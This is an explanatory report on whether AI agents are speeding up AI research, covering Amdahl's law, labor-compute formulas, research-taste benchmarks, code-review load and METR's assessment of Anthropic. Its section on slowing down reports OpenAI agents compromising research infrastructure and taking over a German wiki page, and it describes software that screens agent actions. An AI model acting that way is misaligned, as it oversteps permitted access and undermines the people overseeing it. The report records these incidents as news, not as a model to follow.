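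For its November report, METR tested models on some of that work. It had them design new evaluations for its own research, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best models had improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and welcomed the move to test models on them. There are too few of these tasks to say how fast models are improving at them, and Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

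High reliability matters most when one task depends on another. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a ten-step project without an error about 11% of the time, and at 50% it would almost never do so. In coding, agents can avoid many of these failures by running tests and repeating the steps that fail. They have no such test for whether an experiment was worth running, so a person still has to check that work or errors will accumulate.

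## What sets the pace when agents do most of the work?

Work that agents can't finish alone still takes people's time, which limits how fast a whole project can go. Suppose a project takes ten days, and agents can do eight of those days' work eight times as fast. Those eight days shrink to one and the other two stay the same, so the project takes three days, which is only about 3.3 times as fast overall.

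Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to predict the benefit of faster processors, puts this in a formula:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that agents can speed up, and s is how many times faster they do that work. In the example, p is 0.8 and s is 8, so the speedup is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 3.3. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the two days of other work, so the speedup can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5.

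Making the agents ten times faster (s = 80) would raise the speedup only from 3.3 to 4.8. Letting them take over one of the two days of work still left to people, at the old eightfold speed, would raise it almost as much, to 4.7. Once agents are fast, the pace depends mostly on which kinds of work they still can't do.

If s grows exponentially while p stays at 0.8, the speedup of the whole project follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 5. The formula is the same as for agent hours with a ceiling. So agents could keep getting faster exponentially for years while the pace of research levels off, unless p keeps rising.

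### Why 80% of the code is not 80% of the work

The variable p is the share of people's time that the work took before automation. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, p can't exceed 0.5 even if AI writes every line. Making that half eight times as fast makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast, and faster coding alone could never more than double the job's speed. A common error is to use the share of the work that AI now does as p. For example, Anthropic's figure is that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, and setting p to 0.8 would allow a fivefold speedup.

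AI's share of the code can rise without saving anyone time. Suppose a researcher writes 100 lines a day by hand, and an agent starts adding 400 lines a day of tests that nobody needs. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the researcher's own work takes as long as before.

The same mistake is possible with other measures of AI's share. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters) reports that in August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. Anthropic also said that Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, so people were still spending time on every part, and it would be wrong to use 90% as p and conclude that the ceiling is tenfold.

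Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same project with the same mix of tasks. In practice they do more of whatever has become faster, such as running ten versions of an experiment instead of two. Kwa's formula for researcher uplift reduces to Amdahl's law when the elasticity of substitution is zero, meaning extra code is useless without extra work of every other kind. For a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold coding speedup then gives an uplift of 1.8, against 2.8 under Kwa's basic model. If most of the extra code that Anthropic's staff merged was useful, Amdahl's law underestimates their gain.

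### Research also needs chips

A researcher who works 2.8 times as fast doesn't make the laboratory 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Ryan Greenblatt gives a rule of thumb for combining the two in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speedup ≈ (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of research. Doubling the uplift on the same chips multiplies the rate by only 2^0.55, or about 1.5. An uplift of 2.8 with no additional chips speeds up research by a factor of 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8. To double the pace of research through agents alone, a company would need an uplift of about 3.5.

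Kwa uses this rule to explain how his estimate of the uplift at Anthropic, which was above 2, and the company's statement in April that AI's effect on its overall pace was "well short" of a doubling can both be right. His estimate describes researchers, while the company's statement describes the laboratory as a whole.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment and not a measurement. He considers 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and the reverse as well. The choice matters a good deal:

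| Researcher uplift | Speedup if labor's exponent is 0.3 | Speedup at 0.55 | Speedup at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic in April) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 (Kwa's basic estimate) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 (median in Anthropic's March poll) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

This table is not enough to tell whether an uplift of 2.8 had already doubled the pace of Anthropic's research or raised it by only 40%.

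Greenblatt then accounts for bigger training runs, which he credits with about a third of AI progress and which faster researchers don't directly affect. A research speedup of 1.8 therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.5, and doubling the pace of overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. Anthropic had estimated that this doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift is the fourfold figure from its poll, doubling would take a fortyfold uplift, which Greenblatt finds far too high. Even with labor's exponent at 0.3, a fortyfold uplift would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 2.4. He suspects that the poll and the formula use different meanings of "productivity".

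The uplift in the formula has to describe the same people working faster, and adding workers in parallel helps less than that. The economist Phil Trammell explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A company that doubles everything that goes into making cars can at least make twice as many cars, but if it doubles its research inputs, the second team may rediscover what the first team found, and a second copy of the same blueprint is nearly worthless. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, but that ratio can't be used as the uplift.

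Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies the rate of research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. Agents would have to give researchers an uplift of about 2.5 to match one year of additional chips. In his example, a company's compute grows eightfold in two years and its researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research then goes about five times as fast, but agents account for only a factor of two.

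A more serious doubt is that the formula lets labor make up for a shortage of chips without limit, so a thousandfold uplift on a fixed stock of chips would give a 45-fold research speedup. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that labor can replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates suggest. But Epoch AI points out that some improvements to training methods have more effect in larger training runs. Researchers limited to small experiments could underrate or miss such improvements, however well they planned the experiments. How much this matters over many rounds of self-improvement is a separate question.

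### Choosing the next step

People still make most of the decisions about what to try, which results to trust and when to give up. Anthropic calls this research taste and judgment, and says people keep an advantage in it for now. Without a measure of how good agents are at it, nobody can say how far p will rise.

Anthropic built a test from real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments where a researcher's choice sent the session off course for a while. It gave several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April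 2026.

Anthropic had chosen moments where the human did badly, so it also tested 127 moments where the human's next move was strong. The models' proposals won only about 20% of the time in that set. That low rate gives some reassurance about the judge, because a judge that simply preferred Claude's style would have favored Claude in both sets.

The two results together give a rough estimate of when replacing researchers' choices with the model's would usually help. If a share q of all research decisions resembles the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model beats the human in 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of cases. This exceeds one half only when q is above 68%, that is, when researchers are going astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions. Most decisions probably fall somewhere between the two sets, so this is only a guide. Well below that threshold, the model can still be useful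 as a second opinion if researchers can tell when to listen to it, since it wins 64% of the time when they are about to go wrong.

### Designing experiments on a fixed budget

The test also started where the researcher did, with a problem that a person had already chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) explicitly has the same restriction. It defines research taste as picking problems worth solving, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but its benchmark covers only the last two.

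A model being tested on TasteVal describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 chip and reports back. The model keeps planning experiments until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions without AI help in planning their experiments. They used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

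The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold at once because scores rise slowly with chip time, so a model that is only slightly better overall may reach the expert's score in a fraction of the hours. A forecast depends heavily on which trend it uses, since a year of growth is sixteenfold at the first rate and less than twofold at the second.

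In Greenblatt's formula, compute efficiency has the same effect as extra chips. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 would give 2.3^0.45, or about 1.5 times the research from the same hardware, if it carried over to a real laboratory. It may not, because TasteVal's tasks give quick, clear scores and frontier research seldom does. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell by the same proportion, it would be about 1.1, and the gain in research would be about 5%. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the human experts had seen their scores.

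Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. It found none with a major component that didn't already exist in the literature, and a search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either. But the human experts' submissions had none, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models. The models' clearer weakness was in deciding which results to believe. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check its result.

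### Six days on an open question

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow evaluation" for a trial in which an agent works on the same question as an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the agent's answer like a conference submission. In one such trial, researchers rejected two agent-written papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

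The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, handled the engineering. They repaired crashing rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

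The agents went wrong in choosing a direction. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no such method could work. One human grader called that inference "a huge leap".

The agents could also consult AI reviewers, and their own reviewing agent never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never looked for a different approach. This suggests that AI is somewhat better at judging research than at acting on those judgments. Kirgis and colleagues add that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

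They reran one of the two questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own coding tool, in case their software had limited the first agents. The new agent found a better dataset but repeated most of the failures. It spent its entire $3,000 budget in about two days.

Some members of the core team say they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Their most important reservation is that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind. If a laboratory can make most of its progress by improving measurable scores, the agents' poor results on the two papers matter less.

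### Can judgment catch up, and does it need to?

One of Favaro and Clark's replies to the objection that people still do the part that matters is that research taste may be like explaining a joke, something AI fails at for a time and then learns. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test and the trend on TasteVal support this. But both tests measure decisions inside a problem that someone else chose. There is no comparable series for choosing the problem or for knowing when to start again. The shadow evaluations cover only a few models from the same few months, too short a span to show a trend. Agents in these evaluations did better with more reasoning, which suggests the ability isn't fixed.

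The other reply is that most progress is incremental. Anthropic tests this kind of work by giving each new model code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

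The NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible, leaves much less room for improvement because people have already optimized it heavily. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labor. After spending more than $10,000 on early agent runs, METR put the agents' "expenditure horizon", a dollar measure of optimizing ability, at between zero and $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues list another experiment on the speedrun, in which the company Prime Intellect reported that agents beat its human baseline. So agents can improve even heavily optimized code, but a 52-fold gain on fresh code is a poor guide to how much.

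Favaro and Clark conclude that people could spend their time setting directions, a "single-digit fraction" of the work, while Claude does the rest. If that fraction took 5% of the original working time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to twentyfold, well above what the weak forecast requires. But nobody has published how researchers divided their time before agents arrived, and the 5% would also have to cover checking the agents' work.

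### Checking the work

Code review grows as agents write more code, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the part agents don't speed up stays the same size. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the main results of a study by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton of companies that adopted AI coding tools. Developers produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in finished software. The average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers left 35% more comments per change, and the proportion of employees doing reviews rose by 14%.

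This is much better evidence than one company's account of itself. The latest version of the study covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. But most of those firms aren't AI laboratories, and their staff may use agents less heavily than Anthropic's or OpenAI's do.

Longer review can substantially reduce the overall speedup from agents. Suppose a change takes a day to write and half a day to review. If agents write it eight times as fast, the total time falls from 1.5 days to 0.625, a speedup of 2.4 times. If review then takes 50% longer, because there is more code and it needs more correction, the total is 0.875 days and the speedup is only 1.7 times.

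At Meta, the load on reviewers has risen further. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that over about a year, significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 106% and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases give colleagues about three times as much code to read per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling.

Companies can also use AI to do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated reviewer reads every proposed change, and the company calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, leaving the rest for people or other tests to find. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with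 the volume. Developers said AI helped more when their organization gave people time for reviewing, when authors checked their code more before submitting it, and when reviewers concentrated on the most important concerns.

A company could also drop human review and let agents merge code themselves. Work would go faster, but more mistakes would go unnoticed. For some kinds of oversight, automatic checks already work at a scale no human team could match. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in the month. Such screening can stop a forbidden action, but it doesn't check whether an experiment was a good idea.

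### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also choose to limit the pace. On July 20, 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page. Such incidents have more chances to happen when more agents work for longer, so growth in agent work can itself lead to a pause.

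On August 7, early evidence that the model Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine it to more secure research environments. OpenAI reported that over the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Restricting one class of model therefore barely reduced how much computing OpenAI's researchers did. It probably slowed progress somewhat, because researchers presumably turned to work they had ranked lower, but OpenAI's figures don't show by how much, and they cover only one week and one kind of training. Researchers couldn't get around a limit on total compute by switching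 to other work, but a company would have to accept idle chips.

A brief pause and a lasting restriction also affect a forecast differently. If agent work stops for two weeks and then grows at the old rate, every later point on the curve comes two weeks late. A permanent rule, such as requiring a person to approve each large experiment, adds to the part of the work that agents can't speed up, which lowers the limit on the overall speedup.

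Competition discourages both. Favaro and Clark write that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who leads. They expect Anthropic would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and they note that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its published figures on AI's share of research and on compute to shift if developers coordinated in this way.

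## Has AI progress sped up, and did agents cause it?

Trials, surveys and formulas give estimates of how much agents should speed up AI research. Testing those estimates requires a measure of AI progress and evidence that agents caused any speedup, rather than more chips, more money or a new way of training models. Progress sped up in 2024, before agents were much use to researchers. Whether it sped up again in 2026, and why, is still in dispute.

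### How a capabilities index works

A benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. A capabilities index avoids this problem by pooling easy and hard benchmarks. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, pools 37 of them, according to Todd.

The method is item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics benchmarks:

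p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

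A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the known results. Suppose a is 1 throughout, model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3. The models can be compared because both took test 2. If we set the difficulty of test 2 to zero, and A scores 50% on it and B scores 88%, then A's ability is 0 and B's is 2. If B also scores 50% on test 3, the difficulty of test 3 must be 2, so A should score about 12% on it, even though A never took it.

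Anthropic keeps an internal version of the ECI, called the AECI, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's method, few results link the private tests to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Todd heard that Anthropic had mistakenly given the 130 to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made Anthropic's newer scores too high. A mistake of this kind stretches the whole scale evenly, so it doesn't change the ratio of two growth rates. A different formula for p could stretch the top of the scale more than the bottom, which would make steady progress look like acceleration. By Naam's rule of thumb, a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling in the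 length of task a model can do, so "twice as fast" on the index means that task length doubles in half the time.

### The slope ratio

To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its scores over time, joined at a break date T:

score = c + b₁t before the break

score = c + b₁T + b₂(t − T) after the break

The slope ratio is b₂ ÷ b₁. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means scores rise twice as many points a year after the break as before.

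The result depends on where the break goes and which model comes last. Epoch AI's list of the best public models shows how much. Lines drawn between pairs of models on the list give these rates, against the average of about 14 points a year since September 2024:

| From | To | Points per year | Ratio to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 18.2 | 1.3 |
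| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 21.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 15.0 | 1.1 |

GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5 had two months earlier, so a line drawn from GPT-5 Pro starts low and climbs steeply. The slope of a line fitted to all the models would vary less than the slopes of these two-point lines. Each score is also uncertain. The interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 165, a range equal to about five months of progress.

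### The acceleration of 2024

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration without relying on a single choice of breakpoint. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

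A flexible curve can always match past data at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, measured how far off its forecasts were over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also tried four ways of choosing which models to count, and checked whether removing a few observations changed which curve predicted best.

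Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Those three were best described by two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

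WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. Epoch AI also had only a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend. The three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

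Agents probably didn't cause this acceleration, because it came too early. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, dates it to at least 18 months before coding agents helped researchers, and doubts that AI sped up any researcher at an AI company before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex came out in autumn 2025. By then, a change in how companies trained models had nearly doubled the pace of frontier progress. A second doubling is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that agents caused it.

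### Mythos Preview and the return to trend

The next possible break in the trend came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had fitted a line through its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and that line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed, scored 1 point above it, within the usual error.

A little algebra gives the slope ratio that each model implies. Suppose the earlier models lie on the old line, and a new model appears τ years after the break and d points above the line. The old trend would have added b₁τ points in that time, and the new model added b₁τ + d. So the ratio is

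b₂ ÷ b₁ = 1 + d ÷ (b₁ × τ)

| Time from break to new model | Ratio using Mythos Preview | Ratio using Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 24 months | 1.2 | 1.0 |

One model could thus support a claim of either more than threefold acceleration or almost none. Anthropic's calculation includes only models that set a new record, so it leaves out Opus 4.7, which scored lower than Mythos Preview.

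The formula also helps distinguish a jump from a lasting change of pace. Two joined lines can't represent a sudden jump, so the fit shows the jump as a steeper slope. If progress then continues at the old rate, d stays the same while τ grows, and the ratio falls back toward 1. In a lasting acceleration, d keeps growing.

Todd considered several explanations for Mythos Preview's jump on the index. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging. The model might also have done better because it was larger. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large, and a company can't repeat an increase like that every few months. Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend, which fits this explanation well if it was closer in size to earlier Opus models. Todd also considered whether models had begun to learn general skills for long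 tasks, in which case the acceleration should continue.

Todd was most doubtful that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to cause the jump. Staff said Opus 4.6, their best model before Mythos Preview, made them about twice as productive, but Todd thinks such self-reports run high. He estimates that if researchers were really 1.6 times as productive, AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months, which is three times as fast.

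### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much more information when it studied Anthropic that autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of what it could examine: unreleased models' scores, training compute, the efficiency of training methods, headcount, spending on agents, and records of which staff contributed to which advances.

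METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that, at that rate, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two, from October 2023 to October 2025. If the old slope was still about 13.6 points a year, the newest models stood about 12 points above the old trend line, roughly twice Mythos Preview's margin in April, so a single jump in April can't account for the gap.

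Much of the evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished between July and October. Anthropic's published estimate, in the model card for Claude Haiku 5.5, had been 1.7, and Infobae reports that the newer models account for the difference. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

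A chart that adds unreleased models also has to date them the same way as the older ones. If it placed old models at their release and new ones at the end of training, and release normally came three months after training ended, twelve months of ordinary progress would appear to take nine. That alone would make progress look about 1.3 times as fast.

The confidence interval reflects scatter in the scores under one method. When METR changed the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for this lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores would understate a real acceleration.

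METR's list of possible errors is fairly balanced between overestimates and underestimates. It may overestimate the acceleration because the index favors tasks that are easy to check, because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI. The bias toward checkable tasks is a practical concern. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. METR may also underestimate the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has at times lagged behind models' real-world effects.

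METR's team had expected a smaller acceleration, because diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute made a large one seem unlikely unless some other input had grown remarkably. Team members still disagreed after seeing the evidence, though most came to believe the pace had about doubled.

### How much of the speedup is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. If progress now runs at 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

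As a rough check, the labor-and-compute formula implies that agents would have to give researchers an uplift of about 3.8 to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is above Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for mid-2026 and far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October. It is possible, since the autumn's models were stronger than the ones Kwa considered, but the true uplift would have to be much closer to Kwa's estimate than to the staff's, and the newest models would still have to add a large gain.

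By the same formula, agents probably did not cause the break in October 2025. Anthropic's code per person in the last quarter of that year was 2.5 times its old level. Kwa's square-root rule converts that to an uplift of about 1.6, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. In the spring of 2026, when code per person was eight times its old level, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. METR likewise says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later.

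METR found that AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers, and that contributions made entirely by AI were not yet the main source of the speedup. In May, METR had criticized the company for failing to consider in a risk report that research could accelerate a good deal before AI fully automated it.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a few cases, Anthropic had not shown METR the information at all. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted evidence and that its own findings depended on what was missing. METR acknowledges that the public must trust its judgment more than is ideal.

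Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

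Anthropic's earlier statements were also more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company announced in August that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of that report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it reassured readers without showing how close the estimate was to two.

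### Catching up looks like accelerating

Suppose company A gains 8 points a year until January 2025, when it adopts a new training method, and 16 points a year from then on. Company B does the same one year later. Anyone who looks only at company B will find a slope ratio of 2 starting in January 2026, about when its staff began to rely on agents, even though the new training method caused the whole speedup.

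In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's recent acceleration was a matter of catching up with OpenAI. The best score across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's own scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's scores rose slightly faster than OpenAI's before either company sped up and again after both had, which is how Anthropic caught up. If agents had caused a second acceleration, the industry's best scores should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

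This is the strongest alternative to METR's explanation, and it fits the public scores, the best of which rose about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, close to the average since 2024. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break, so this explanation requires that the new method took that long to reach full scale. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers also falls between the figure near 1 that pure catching up would give and the 2 that an industry-wide doubling would give.

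### More money and cheaper starting points

Higher spending, like catching up, can speed up progress without help from agents. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports from Anthropic's stock prospectus that the company's revenue rose nearly fourteenfold, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its costs were tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly for chips and computing. Money on that scale also pays for more experiments, data and researchers, and METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule out any of these.

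Agents complicate this explanation because they bring in much of the money. Customers pay for Claude to write their code, and Anthropic uses the revenue to buy chips for training a better Claude. Progress would then fund further progress even if no agent did AI research, but this loop would slow down when customers stopped increasing their spending.

A company can also get a burst of progress by shifting money toward a method it has barely used. Popst suggests that AI companies are doing this with methods that cost far more to scale up but started from very low levels. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute. Increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to total training compute. Another tenfold increase makes it as large as the original total and nearly doubles the compute needed. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the company's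 total compute. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain in ability, progress will be fast at first and then slow down, with no change in researchers' productivity.

The history of time horizons partly fits this pattern. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a forecasting forum, the 80% horizon barely grew after GPT-4, rose quickly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier growth rate after OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The post tentatively suggests that other factors, such as companies letting models use more compute while they answer, are temporarily speeding up the growth of time horizons.

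### Telling the causes apart

The most direct test is to measure how much compute a company now needs to match an older model, rather than how good its newest model is. Amodei estimated that work done by people improved this efficiency fourfold a year. If the pace doubled, the improvement would be sixteenfold, because two years of progress would fit into one. A larger training run would not affect this measure, so it is harder to confuse progress with spending.

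Likewise, staff and experiments can help explain a speedup only if they started growing faster. Research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so a company needs more researchers and more experimental compute every year to keep progress steady. If experimental compute tripled in the year before October 2025 and again in the year after, it can't explain why progress sped up, but it could explain some of the change if it grew fivefold in the second year. METR received data on efficiency, compute and headcount, so it could make many of these comparisons, but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from repeating them.

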